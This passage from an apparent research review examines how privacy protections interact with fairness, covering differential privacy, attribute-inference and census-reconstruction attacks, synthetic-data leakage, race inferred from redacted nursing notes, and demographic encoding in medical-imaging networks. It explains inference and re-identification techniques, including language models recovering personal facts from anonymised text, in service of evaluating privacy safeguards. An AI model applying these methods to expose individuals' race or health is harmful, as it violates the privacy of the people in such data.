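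Later work limited how much the noise can harm fairness. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) shows that the usual measures of group fairness change only gradually as a model's parameters change, so as the training data grow, the private model's fairness approaches that of the same model trained without noise. The bound is tighter when the model's scores are far from the cut-off.

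District 1 has a 46% approval rate in the lender's file and would need 20 more approvals to reach 50%. At ε = 1, the chance that noise adds that many is about one in a billion. If the district had only 50 applicants, 23 of them approved, noise of just over two would be enough, which happens about 7% of the time. The lender would then approve both districts, and the gap between G and H would disappear by chance. Noise can therefore reduce measured bias as well as add to it, as Hajian also observed of Laplace noise. The bound does not protect against existing bias. With 500 people in each district, the private model keeps the 60-point gap almost exactly.

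Adding the randomness to the decision instead of the data can narrow such a gap. *Improving fairness and privacy in selection problems* studies the exponential mechanism, which picks applicants at random but gives those with higher scores a greater chance. If one applicant from each district competes for a single loan, strict ranking always chooses the one from district 2. The mechanism in its standard form chooses that applicant about 52% of the time at ε = 1 and 86% of the time at ε = 20, so stronger privacy (a smaller ε) brings the two applicants closer to an even chance. The lender loses accuracy whenever the higher score was deserved.

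*Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms for institutions that face restrictions on collecting attributes such as race. Both need data on each person's group during training, and both aim to equalise false-positive and false-negative rates between groups under differential privacy. The simpler one adjusts a finished model separately for each group, so the institution has to know an applicant's group when it makes a decision, and a court might regard that as unequal treatment. The other builds fairness into the training and produces a model that doesn't need the applicant's group to make a decision. Jagielski and colleagues found that the trade-off between privacy, fairness and accuracy can be milder when the model is allowed to use the group in its decisions.

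## Attempts to recover attributes from published tables and synthetic records

Proofs establish limits on what any outsider could infer from a release. To find out what outsiders can infer in practice, researchers guess each person's hidden attribute from the release and check the guesses against the true records.

The share of correct guesses means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of blind guessing and of guesses about similar people who are not in the data. In a town that is 85% White, someone who has seen no data and guesses "White" every time is right 85% of the time. A release that raises this to 95% adds ten percentage points, but even those may come from patterns that hold across the town. In that case, guesses would be just as accurate for residents whose records were never in the file.

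### Three groups of four patients

Counting alone reveals some weaknesses. In each row below, an outsider knows which group of four matching records contains a person's record, but not which of the four it is.

| Weakness | Values in the group | Value in question | Share in the whole file | Share in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | Cancer, cancer, cancer, cancer | Cancer | 42% | 100% |
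| Background knowledge | Heart disease, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection | Viral infection | 33% | 50% |
| Skewness | Positive, positive, negative, negative | Positive | 1% | 50% |

The homogeneous group is Bob's, from the 4-anonymous hospital table. The group below it contains Umeko, a pen-friend of Alice's whom Machanavajjhala and colleagues also invented. She is a 21-year-old Japanese woman from ZIP code 13068, so hers is one of rows 1 to 4. The table leaves her with an even chance of either condition, but Alice knows that heart disease is very rare among Japanese people and concludes that Umeko has a virus. Machanavajjhala and colleagues derived a formula for such conclusions. If n(s) is the number of people in the group with condition s, then

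Pr(s) ∝ n(s) × f(s | exact attributes) / f(s | published attributes),

where f is how common the condition is in the population among people with those attributes. Suppose heart disease is a tenth as common among young Japanese women as among everyone who fits the group's blurred description, and viral infections are equally common in both. The weights are then 2 × 0.1 for heart disease and 2 × 1 for a virus, which makes a virus 91% likely. The release contributed only the fact that Umeko has one of two conditions, and Alice's general knowledge did the rest. The group is 2-diverse, so ℓ-diversity with ℓ = 2 would not have helped.

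The skewed group is a four-row version of the virus-test example from Li and colleagues, and it satisfies ℓ-diversity at ℓ = 2. A group of four negative results would fail, although it would only raise the chance that a member tested negative from 99% to 100%. The rule is also hard to satisfy when one result is rare. A file of 10,000 people with 100 positives can have at most 100 groups that each contain both results, so the groups must average at least 100 people.

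### Classifiers trained on the release

Alice looked only at the group that contained her target. *Attacks on Privacy and deFinetti's Theorem* (Kifer, 2009) showed that an outsider can guess more accurately by learning from all the groups together. The experiment used a publishing method called Anatomy, which leaves the quasi-identifiers exact and lists the sensitive values in a separate table, linked only by group number. If a group has two members and two different conditions, the publisher assumes each member has a 50% chance of having either one.

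Kifer's small example shows why that assumption fails.

| Group | Members | Conditions listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two smokers | Cancer, flu |
| 2 | Two non-smokers | Flu, none |
| 3 | One smoker, one non-smoker | Cancer, none |
| 4 | Two smokers | Cancer, none |
| 5 | Two non-smokers | Flu, none |
| 6 | One smoker, one non-smoker | Cancer, none |

Every group with a smoker has a case of cancer, and the two groups without smokers have none. Someone who notices this will suspect that the smoker in group 6 is the one with cancer. Kifer calculated that the non-smoker in that group has about a 16% chance of having cancer, not 50%.

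For the full experiment, Kifer used 30,162 US census records, with occupation, which had 14 values, as the sensitive column. The classifier guessed occupation from type of employer, family relationship, gender and salary class, and Kifer checked its guesses for 1,000 randomly chosen people.

| People per group | Random pick within the group | Kifer's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 77% |
| 3 | 33% | 58% |
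| 4 | 25% | 41% |

With groups of four, the classifier assigned a probability of at least 80% to one occupation for about 11% of people, but only 67% of those predictions were correct. Although the experiment covered only Anatomy, Kifer expected a similar approach to work on coarsened tables. These tables give a classifier less to learn from, because an age band of 16 to 45 hides differences between people aged 16 and 45.

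Guessing at random within the group is the right baseline for judging the publisher's assumption, but that guess already uses the released data. In a nearly identical version of the census file, someone who always guessed the most common occupation would be right 13% of the time. Raising that to 50% requires a list of two occupations that includes the person's own. No outsider could get such a list for someone who wasn't in the file. Much of Kifer's success therefore depended on the target's own record.

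Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, found a very different balance under differential privacy. In this experiment the outsider sees no individual records, only noisy counts such as the number of people in each occupation at each level of education. From these counts, a simple classifier called naive Bayes gives each possible occupation s the score

Pr(s) × Pr(education | s) × Pr(sex | s) × …,

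with one factor for each quasi-identifier, and picks the highest. A person's record affects one count per column, so the noise needed to hide it is modest. For ε between 0.1 and 1, the noise ran to single or double digits in a file of 30,718 people. That is enough to hide one person and too little to hide the link between schooling and occupation.

Cormode ran the classifier on the census file and on a 1997 survey of 10,108 internet users. Accuracy declined only gradually as ε fell, and the classifier still did better than trivial guessing at ε = 0.01, a very strict privacy setting. For some people, it also assigned a very high probability to its prediction.

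| File | Hidden attribute | Possible values | Share with the commonest value | People for whom the classifier was over 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Occupation | 14 | 13% | About 1% |
| Census | Marital status | 7 | 45% | 25% |
| Internet survey | Occupation | 5 | 23% | 17% |
| Internet survey | Household income | 9 | 18% | 3% |

Among these people, up to 85% of its guesses were correct, depending on the file and the attribute.

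Cormode also held some census records back before computing the counts. The classifier was about as accurate for those people as for the people in the data, so a person's own record added almost nothing to the guess about them, as differential privacy guarantees. Cormode still counts the result as a disclosure, because an outsider is unlikely to pay for a large survey or genetic study to build such a classifier but can build one for free from the published statistics. Bun and colleagues and their critics disagree about whether that violates anyone's privacy.

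An outsider's total gain over blind guessing can therefore be split in two:

total gain = (accuracy for people outside the data − blind guessing) + (accuracy for people in the data − accuracy for people outside it).

The first bracket measures what population patterns add, and the second what a person's own record adds. Some measures of leakage don't separate the two. *HyObscure* (Han, Yang and Wu, 2021) defines leakage as the improvement in an outsider's best possible guess after seeing the release. With the standard logarithmic penalty for wrong guesses, this equals H(Y) − H(Y | release), where H is the entropy of the hidden attribute Y. This quantity also limits how accurately anyone can guess. If 14 occupations are equally common and a release leaks one bit, every outsider will be wrong at least 47% of the time. In the lender's file, where each district is 80% one group, learning someone's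 district reduces the entropy of their group from 1 bit to about 0.72. The leakage is therefore about 0.28 bits, even for a resident who never applied for a loan.

### Race from a surname and an address

BISG, the method that Bun and colleagues defend as science, relies entirely on population patterns. It combines two kinds of public table. The US Census Bureau lists the racial makeup of every surname that occurs at least 100 times, which came to about 160,000 names in the 2010 version according to *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*. The Bureau also publishes the number of residents of each race in every census block, the smallest area it reports on, often a single city block. Bayes' rule then gives

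Pr(race | surname, place) ∝ Pr(race | surname) × Pr(place | race).

In a hypothetical example, a woman lives on a block with 138 residents and has a surname whose bearers are 45% White, 50% Black and 5% Hispanic. The example uses round national populations of 200 million White, 40 million Black and 50 million Hispanic residents.

| Race | Share of people with the surname | Residents of the block | Share of the national group living there | Product | Probability |
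|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 45% | 120 | 6 per 10 million | 270 | 71% |
| Black | 50% | 8 | 2 per 10 million | 100 | 26% |
| Hispanic | 5% | 10 | 2 per 10 million | 10 | 3% |

Based on her surname alone, the best guess is that she is Black, by a narrow margin, but adding her address changes the best guess to White. For each racial group, the formula uses the share of the group's national population that lives on the block. It doesn't use the block's racial mix because the surname figures already reflect that the country has more White people than Black people. The formula also assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group, which is false on a street where several branches of one family live.

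Noise in the block counts changes the estimated probabilities more easily than it changes the classification. If noise raised the count of Black residents from 8 to 11, the chance that the woman is Black would go from 26% to 33%, and the method would still classify her as White. The count would have to reach 22 to change her classification.

*The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) used census counts to predict the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, where voters report their own race when they register. The Census Bureau had run its 2010 counts through the differentially private system it was building for the 2020 census, so the researchers could compare predictions from the original and noisy counts. The table shows how often the predicted race was wrong.

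| Block counts used | Surname and address | Full name and address |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 counts as first published | 15.1% | 10.0% |
| Noisy, ε = 4.5 | 15.6% | 10.3% |
| Noisy, ε = 12.2 | 15.1% | 9.9% |
| Noisy, ε = 19.61 | 15.5% | 10.2% |

About 70% of these voters are White, so guessing that every voter is White would be wrong for about 30%. Using surname and address to predict race halves that error, and the noise in the Bureau's counts hardly affects the result. The errors don't fall steadily as ε rises, partly because the Bureau also changed how it adjusted the noisy counts before the last version.

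Three things limit these results. Kenny and colleagues took some of their name statistics from the voter files of six southern states, including North Carolina, so those statistics already included many of the people being classified. This probably lowers all the error rates, especially those for full names, but shouldn't much affect the comparison between original and noisy counts. The Bureau had also altered the 2010 counts already by swapping some records between places to protect them. Finally, all three values of ε are large. Even the strictest allows one person's record to change the probability of a result by a factor of 90, so the test can't show how accurate the predictions would be with much heavier noise.

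Error rates also differed by race. With surname, address and the original counts, the method misclassified 7.5% of White voters, 29.1% of Black voters and 36.2% of Asian voters. An official who treated the predictions as fact would misclassify Black voters at nearly four times the rate of White voters. When Kenny and colleagues switched to the noisy counts, the overall error rate barely changed, but individual predictions shifted enough to matter in small local elections.

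### Rebuilding records from census totals

In a small area, summary statistics can expose individuals. Suppose a block has three residents, two women and a man. Their average age is 40, and the women's average age is 45, so the man must be 30. Another table shows that the only resident under 35 is Black. None of the tables lists age, sex and race together, yet a reader can work out that a 30-year-old Black man lives on the block.

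In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone who gets accurate enough answers to enough questions about a dataset can rebuild most of it. In 2018, the Census Bureau, which publishes billions of figures, tried this on its own 2010 tables. According to *Equitable differential privacy*, the rebuilt records were exactly right on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for 46.48% of the population, and for 70.98% if age could be off by a year. These figures are rates of agreement between the rebuilt records and the confidential ones, which can be calculated without names, although the article describes the people as re-identified. To attach names, the Bureau then matched the rebuilt records to commercial databases. Kenny and colleagues write that the experiment revealed the race of 17% of respondents and helped persuade the Bureau to adopt differential privacy.

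Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, objected that the Bureau hadn't compared its results with chance. They simulated random guessing and found that it would produce most of the reported matches. A rough calculation shows why. If ages are spread evenly over 75 years, there are 150 combinations of age and sex. On a block with 100 residents, a randomly invented person has about a 49% chance of matching at least one resident's age and sex. If nearly everyone on the block is White and non-Hispanic, guessing race and ethnicity as well hardly lowers that chance. On a block with ten residents, the chance of matching age and sex is only about 6%.

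The Bureau's researchers, led by John Abowd, responded in 2023 with a test whose results are harder to explain by chance. They looked at blocks where the published tables allowed only one possible set of records. Within those blocks, they examined 3.4 million people who stood out from their neighbours and did not belong to the block's most common racial and ethnic group, so guessing that group would always be wrong. An outsider could infer these people's race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

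Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the 46% figure proved little. The 2023 result is much better evidence because it concerns people for whom a guess based on population patterns would be wrong. It also shows that people who differ from their neighbours lose the most privacy when a statistical office publishes exact totals for small areas. The totals may completely expose the only Black resident of an otherwise White block, but they reveal almost nothing about a White resident that the address doesn't already suggest.

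### Synthetic records

Synthetic records can reveal the same sensitive attributes as the tables they are generated from. If the hospital generates synthetic patients from its counts by age band and condition, every synthetic patient in their thirties will have cancer because all four real ones do, and Alice can still infer Bob's diagnosis. If the hospital had 4,000 patients in their thirties and 70% had cancer, the synthetic file would show roughly the same share with or without Bob's record, so Alice would learn only the approximate cancer rate for that age group.

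In 2022, Theresa Stadler and colleagues compared the risk of publishing synthetic data from a range of generators with the risk of publishing the original records. They found that the synthetic files either failed to prevent inference or lost much of their usefulness, and offered no better trade-off than older methods of anonymisation. The amount of protection was also hard to predict, because a publisher can't easily tell which details a generator has kept, as they could if they had simply coarsened ages.

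In 2024, Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai and colleagues showed that synthetic data can reveal sensitive attributes from ordinary records. Earlier research had suggested that the danger was mostly confined to outliers. The team treated the synthetic file as a source of approximate statistics and applied the kind of reconstruction that Dinur and Nissim had studied. Their attack could be highly accurate, and they designed the test to show that the accuracy came from the targets' own records rather than population patterns.

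If a researcher replaces someone's hidden yes-or-no attribute with the result of a coin flip before fitting the generator, nothing else about that person can help an outsider predict it. Any accuracy above 50% must come from that person's own record. Annamalai and colleagues also found that publishing more synthetic records made the data more useful but the attack far more effective. The best generator they tested, which was differentially private, combined good protection with reasonable usefulness only in particular settings.

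An organisation may also keep the synthetic records to itself and let outsiders use only a model trained on them. Slokom (2024), in *Towards Purpose-Aware Privacy-Preserving Techniques for Predictive Applications*, studied a model that predicts whether people will move house. An attacker queries the model and uses its predictions to infer sensitive facts about a group of people. Slokom replaced the original training data with synthetic data and applied further privacy techniques to it. The model performed about as well as before, but some attacks became only slightly less successful. This would be expected if those attacks relied largely on patterns that the model also needed for its predictions.

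Slokom found a similar leak in systems that recommend products or films. An outsider who saw only a person's recommendations could infer some of their personal attributes. This was true both of recommenders that used such attributes as input and of standard ones that used only people's past preferences.

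## Race and sex recovered from de-identified text and images

A publisher can delete the race column from a table, but clues to race or sex in a nurse's note, a letter or an X-ray may be spread throughout the wording or pixels. Machine-learning models detect many of these clues, including some that experts can't see. Researchers still disagree about how often a model trained for another purpose, such as diagnosis, relies on them.

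### What medical de-identification removes

In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) no longer restricts health records once a hospital has de-identified them. The Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the rule, describes two ways to do this in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, full-face photographs, dates more exact than a year and most places smaller than a state. Under expert determination, a specialist in de-identification confirms that the risk of a recipient identifying a patient is "very small".

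Race and sex are not on the Safe Harbor list, so a hospital can publish both. The rule protects patients' identities, which race and sex alone rarely reveal. HHS cites an estimate that year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a ZIP code together single out only about 0.04% of US residents. An expert would treat race as another quasi-identifier, a concern mainly when it helps single out someone such as an Asian man born in January 1915 who lives in a particular ZIP code.

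The same reasoning applies to free text. The hospital must remove a listed identifier wherever it appears, if it is recognisable as one. In an example from HHS, an intake note contains the words "Newark, NJ" but doesn't show whether they refer to the patient's home, a previous clinic or the site of a car accident. The hospital may leave the words in, but a place name can be a clue to race, so a hospital that wants to hide race has to remove more than the rule requires.

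### Nursing notes without the race words

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, tested how much such extra redaction achieves. They took nursing notes from two teaching hospitals, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Columbia University's medical center in New York. Beth Israel shares de-identified records with researchers through a database called MIMIC. At both hospitals, they kept only patients who described themselves as Black or White.

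To decide which words to delete, the researchers trained a simple model to predict race from the nurses' notes and reviewed the words it relied on most. They removed "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White", in any capitalisation or hyphenation. At Columbia they also removed area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that indicated race. They then trained new models on 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%.

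| | Beth Israel | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28,032 | 29,807 |
| Notes | 668,768 | 3,554,802 |
| Share of patients who were Black | About 10% | About 20% |
| AUC of the best model after redaction | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The AUC stayed above 0.7 in every patient subgroup tested, including people with diabetes, people with obesity and newborns in intensive care.

Some clues to race were terms for conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as "sickle", "asthma" and the abbreviation for high blood pressure. Others were cultural, such as "Baptist" and "Bible" for Black patients at Columbia and "kosher" and "Russian" for White patients.

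Clues about care are more worrying. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" were among the strongest signs that a patient was White, but Adam and colleagues see no clinical reason why bruising should be rarer in Black patients. Nurses may be missing it on darker skin, though the notes alone aren't enough to confirm this. Nurses at Columbia used the word "demanding" for 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. At Beth Israel, notes mentioned a husband for 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women. In one test, adding the words "Loving and caring, independent with cares" to a note about a family visit changed a model's prediction of the patient's race from Black to White.

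Deleting more words helps only a little. When Adam and colleagues deleted common skin-related words from the Beth Israel notes, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.76. When they instead deleted the 25 most predictive words for each race, it was still 0.73.

Adam and colleagues also showed 42 physicians ten redacted notes, half of them about Black patients. The physicians identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time, and in about three-quarters of cases they said they were purely guessing. Those who said they had "some idea" were right only 40% of the time. The researchers conclude that doctors supervising a model would probably not notice if it were relying on race.

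However, the survey can't show that models are better than doctors at this task. The researchers had picked the ten notes so that a model was right about four, wrong about four and undecided about two, so it would have scored around 50% on the same test. Their best models also read every note about a patient, while the doctors saw only one. The survey does show that a doctor learns almost nothing about race from a single redacted note. This is encouraging for redaction meant for human readers, such as removing race from the police reports that some prosecutors read.

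### A biased treatment added to real notes

Predicting race does no harm by itself, so Adam and colleagues tested whether a model trained for another purpose would pick up the same clues. They took real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults at Beth Israel and randomly assigned half of the patients a condition that called for treatment, such as acute pain. They then invented treatment decisions, treating eligible White patients more often than eligible Black ones (for example, 80% against 70%). They trained a model to predict these decisions from the redacted notes and the condition, and repeated the process 100 times for each size of treatment gap.

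When the training data had a 10-point gap, the model recommended treatment to Black patients about 3 points less often than to White patients. When the gap was 30 points, the difference was nearly 10. About a third of the bias therefore remained even though the notes no longer mentioned race. Adam and colleagues suggest that the rest disappeared because the model could predict race only imperfectly, which is consistent with how the gaps shrank in the lender's file.

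The condition was assigned at random, and among patients who had it, only race and chance affected who got the invented treatment, so a consistent gap in treatment could only have come from race. With a real treatment, the same gap might reflect differences in age, symptoms or other illnesses.

But an invented treatment can't show that doctors at Beth Israel withheld care, or how much bias a model would learn from their actual decisions. Real notes contain symptoms and test results that help predict treatment, so a model may rely less on race. Real bias may leave more traces in the notes than invented bias, though. If nurses call a patient "demanding" and doctors then give that patient less pain relief, the model can learn a direct link between the word and the lower rate of treatment. The equal numbers of Black and White patients also matter, because race explains less of the variation in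 treatment when only one patient in ten is Black. The share of bias that carries over at another hospital may therefore not be exactly a third.

### Gender in recommendation letters

The signal can also be weak. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, studied 8,992 letters for applicants to a US anaesthesiology training programme. They replaced the applicants' names with placeholders, then changed male words such as "he" and "father" to their female equivalents. With only the names replaced, a language model identified the applicant's gender 99.9% of the time. After the male words were changed too, the best of three models was right 63% of the time.

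The model identified gender correctly in 63% of the letters, but always guessing "male" would have been right for 69%. Alexander and colleagues nevertheless describe 63% as well above chance. Measuring each gender separately is fairer. The model recognised 40% of the women and 74% of the men, an average of 57%, compared with 50% for blind guessing. The letters still contain some information about gender, but these models could find only a little of it.

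The researchers then masked the remaining words that most strongly predicted sex. "Delightful", "humanitarian" and "children" had predicted women, and "military", "combat" and "humble" had predicted men. The best model's average fell only from 57% to 56%. The accuracy of Llama 2, the largest of the three, rose from 61% to 69%, even though it could no longer distinguish men from women. Its average was 50%, and a model that answered "male" to every letter would get the same accuracy and average.

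Alexander and colleagues had no data on which applicants the programme chose, so the study can't show whether the wording affected anyone's chances. They also point out that masking these words removes real achievements. For example, masking an applicant's military service would remove a clue to gender, but the applicant would also lose credit for having served.

### Language models and anonymised documents

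The models in these experiments needed thousands of examples labelled with race or gender. An outsider can ask a general-purpose language model about the people in a document without any labelled examples.

Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, measured how much a language model can still infer about people from anonymised text. They used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and short, artificial online posts. For every person in each document, they listed the facts a reader could infer from the original text, covering fifteen categories such as sex, age, nationality and occupation, but not race. They anonymised the documents in several ways and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, try to recover the facts. A guess that was right but too vague, such as "California" for Los Angeles, earned half a point.

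| Method of anonymisation | Facts protected in judgments | Facts protected in online posts |
|---|---|---|
| Software trained to recognise and mask identifying words | 33% | 60% |
| Language model told to redact personal details | 67% | 80% |
| Language model that rewrites the text to defeat an attacker | 36% | 87% |

The masking software removed 99.7% of direct identifiers, such as names, from the judgments, but an attacker could still infer two-thirds of the personal facts. The judgments were about fifteen times as long as the posts, which gave the attacker far more context. The rewriting method did poorly on the judgments partly because it is designed to protect one person per document, and each judgment mentions about four. One version protected 47% of the facts about the applicant who brought the case but only 36% of the facts about everyone in the document.

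These figures overstate how much the anonymised text reveals, because Oh and colleagues don't subtract what blind guessing would get right. Newer language models may also infer more than the one they used.

Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, included race in a similar test of twelve anonymisation tools. They generated artificial texts from real census records and asked a language model to recover the planted facts. They counted a person as identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough other facts that fewer than five people in the US were estimated to match. The risk of identification was 44% when the text stated the facts in standard form and 69% when it stated them in unusual forms. When the text only implied the facts, most tools failed to lower the risk.

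Krčo and colleagues chose people with identifying combinations of attributes, so ordinary documents should carry less risk. They also measured only identification, not attribute inference.

The researchers also tested a tool that repeatedly rewrites a text using feedback from an attacking model. It greatly reduced the risk when they told it exactly which attributes to hide, but did worse with a generic or inaccurate list. The Safe Harbor list includes names and dates but not race, so a hospital that gave the list to such a tool would have to add race to it.

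*Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) extends the test to Malaysian records. It argues that anonymisation should have to withstand an attacker, because counting masked words isn't enough. It adds that organisations can expose personal information through prompts, uploaded documents and chat logs even if nobody uses them to train a model.

### Race in medical images

Radiologists have generally assumed that a scan doesn't show a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, and tested some of the networks on images from other hospitals.

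| Type of image | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| X-rays | 0.91–0.99 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |

The patient characteristics tested could not fully explain how the networks predicted race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, far below the networks given the X-rays. Black patients have denser bones on average, but removing the bone-density information from the images left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95.

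The signal was also spread across the image. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one-ninth of a chest X-ray as with the whole image. They still did better than chance on images of four by four pixels. Blurring reduced the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, but blurring X-rays enough to hide race would probably make them useless for diagnosis.

Gichoya and colleagues could not say what the networks were detecting. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* offers a partial answer for ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately from these videos, including at other hospitals. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well to other hospitals. The experiments suggested that the networks predicted race indirectly, from other characteristics that differed between the racial groups in the study. This explanation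 fits the X-ray results less well, because those results held up across hospitals and the characteristics that Gichoya and colleagues tested predicted race poorly. Even so, how accurately networks predict race depends on the type of scan.

### Encoded, used, harmful

The concern is about networks that look for disease in X-rays, since hospitals have little reason to run one that guesses race. For race to bias a diagnosis, the network must encode race in its internal description of the image, use that information in the diagnosis, and produce worse results for some patients as a result.

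There is strong evidence that image networks encode patients' race. To test for this, researchers freeze a network and train a small additional model to predict race from the network's internal representation of an image. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six networks in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using chest X-rays from Beth Israel. The small models distinguished Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83, although nobody had trained the networks to recognise race and several had learned only from everyday photographs.

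It is harder to show that a network uses this information in its diagnoses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks to detect disease in the Beth Israel X-rays, varying the diagnosis, the training method and its settings. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups in the rate of missed disease. The correlation was 0.71 for race in networks that detect effusion (fluid around the lungs), and between 0.59 and 0.82 in the other cases the paper highlights, which concern age, sex, and race and sex combined. The gaps reached 30 percentage points between age groups.

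Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts, but they also note that a network can encode an attribute without using it. A correlation across networks can't rule that out, because a training setting that makes a network encode more about race might separately make it worse at finding disease in some groups.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, directly varied how strongly networks encode an attribute. They trained each network to diagnose a disease and predict the attribute at the same time, adjusting the second task to strengthen or weaken the attribute's traces in the internal representation both tasks share. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, or 125 per test. If a network uses the attribute as a shortcut, the difference in error rates between groups should change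 steadily as the encoding gets stronger.

| Diagnosis | Attribute | Training data | Correlation between encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | Age | As collected | 0.22 |
| Effusion | Age | Patients with effusion 11 years older on average | 0.67 |
| Effusion | Age | Ages balanced | Not significant |
| Enlarged heart | Race | As collected | 0.47 |
| Acne | Age | As collected | Not significant |

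The acne result is the best evidence that a network can encode age without using it to make predictions. People with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the other patients, the networks encoded age strongly, and they missed acne more often in older people. Yet weakening the encoding did not systematically change that gap. Brown and colleagues suggest that the gap may have other causes, such as acne looking different in older skin. The effusion tests support the same point. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on the skewed data.

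However, the test did find a shortcut for race and enlarged hearts. Some of the altered networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the original did not need all of its information about race to be that accurate. The method shows whether a shortcut exists, but not how much of the unfairness it causes.

Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, weakened the encoding more crudely, by rotating, stretching, shrinking and warping the training images. The networks became worse at recognising demographics, and the gap in their error rates fell by 5.45% between racial groups and 22.22% between the sexes. These results are consistent with the networks having used demographics as a shortcut, but distorting an image also changes what a network learns about disease.

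Kim and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion. They removed an attribute from a network's internal description by subtracting the part that a linear formula could predict from that attribute. They then refitted a simple classifier for each of ten X-ray findings and measured how much diagnostic accuracy fell.

| Attribute removed | AUC for predicting the attribute | Average loss in AUC for the findings |
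|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The classifiers depended most on heart failure, although the networks encoded it less clearly than race or sex. Across 24 attributes, the strength of an attribute's association with the finding among the patients best predicted how much performance fell when that attribute was removed, and alone explained about half of the variation. Removing race barely changed the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest AUC, which fell from 0.071 to 0.070.

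The unchanged gap is weaker evidence than it looks. For a category such as race, the subtraction essentially removes each group's average, which shifts all the scores in a group by the same amount. The AUC within a group depends only on the order of the scores, which the shift preserves, so only the refitting could change the gap.

Suppose a classifier gives two ill Black patients scores of 60 and 70 and two healthy ones 30 and 40. If it lowers all four scores by 15 points because of the patients' race, the ill patients still rank above the healthy ones and the AUC is still 1. But with a cut-off of 50, the classifier now misses the ill patient whose score fell from 60 to 45. A uniform markdown would therefore show up in error rates at a fixed cut-off. Kim and colleagues found that one such error rate, the rate of false alarms, differed by 0.14 to 0.17 between age groups and between racial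 groups. These gaps were at least about twice as large as the gaps in AUC.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. After the subtraction, a more flexible model could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91, so the experiment tests only whether simple, linear classifiers use race. The networks were also frozen, whereas hospitals commonly use networks trained further for a particular diagnosis. The result therefore doesn't contradict the shortcut that Brown and colleagues found, because they retrained the networks and measured error rates. It does show that a high AUC for predicting race is a poor measure of how much a diagnosis depends on race.

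A network that uses a sensitive attribute may still benefit patients. Breast cancer is far more common in women, and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a network that ignored this could miss more disease. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes networks that predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays in a way that could help reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain. Harm arises when a network relies on what is typical and fails other patients, such as a man with breast cancer.

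The only evidence of harm is the errors that networks made on stored images. Earlier research cited by Yang and colleagues found that chest X-ray networks underdiagnose Black patients, which could delay their treatment. None of these experiments followed patients to check for delays.

The harm also depends on which hospital uses the network. Yang and colleagues found that training methods designed to remove shortcuts could close the gaps at the hospital that supplied the data. They then tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals, for sixteen combinations of diagnosis and attribute. In five combinations, networks that were fairer at the first hospital tended to be less fair at the others, and in three more they tended only weakly to be fairer there too. Networks that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest in new hospitals, so encoding can be a warning sign even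 though it doesn't prove that a network uses the information.

Brown and colleagues' test for race works only with data that records patients' race. Safe Harbor doesn't require hospitals to remove race before sharing X-rays, but if a hospital removes it, nobody using the shared file can run the test, even though a neural network can still infer race from the images.

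## Models trained on anonymised, randomised and synthetic tables

To measure how privacy protection changes a model's decisions, researchers train the same kind of classifier on the original records and on a protected version, then compare the two models' decisions for each group. Any bias in the original data affects both models, so a consistent difference between them comes from the protection.

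These comparisons need a group column, at least in the test records. Most also keep that column in the training data in a coarsened, randomised or synthetic form, so they measure how distortion changes decisions more than how well a model can infer a missing attribute from proxies.

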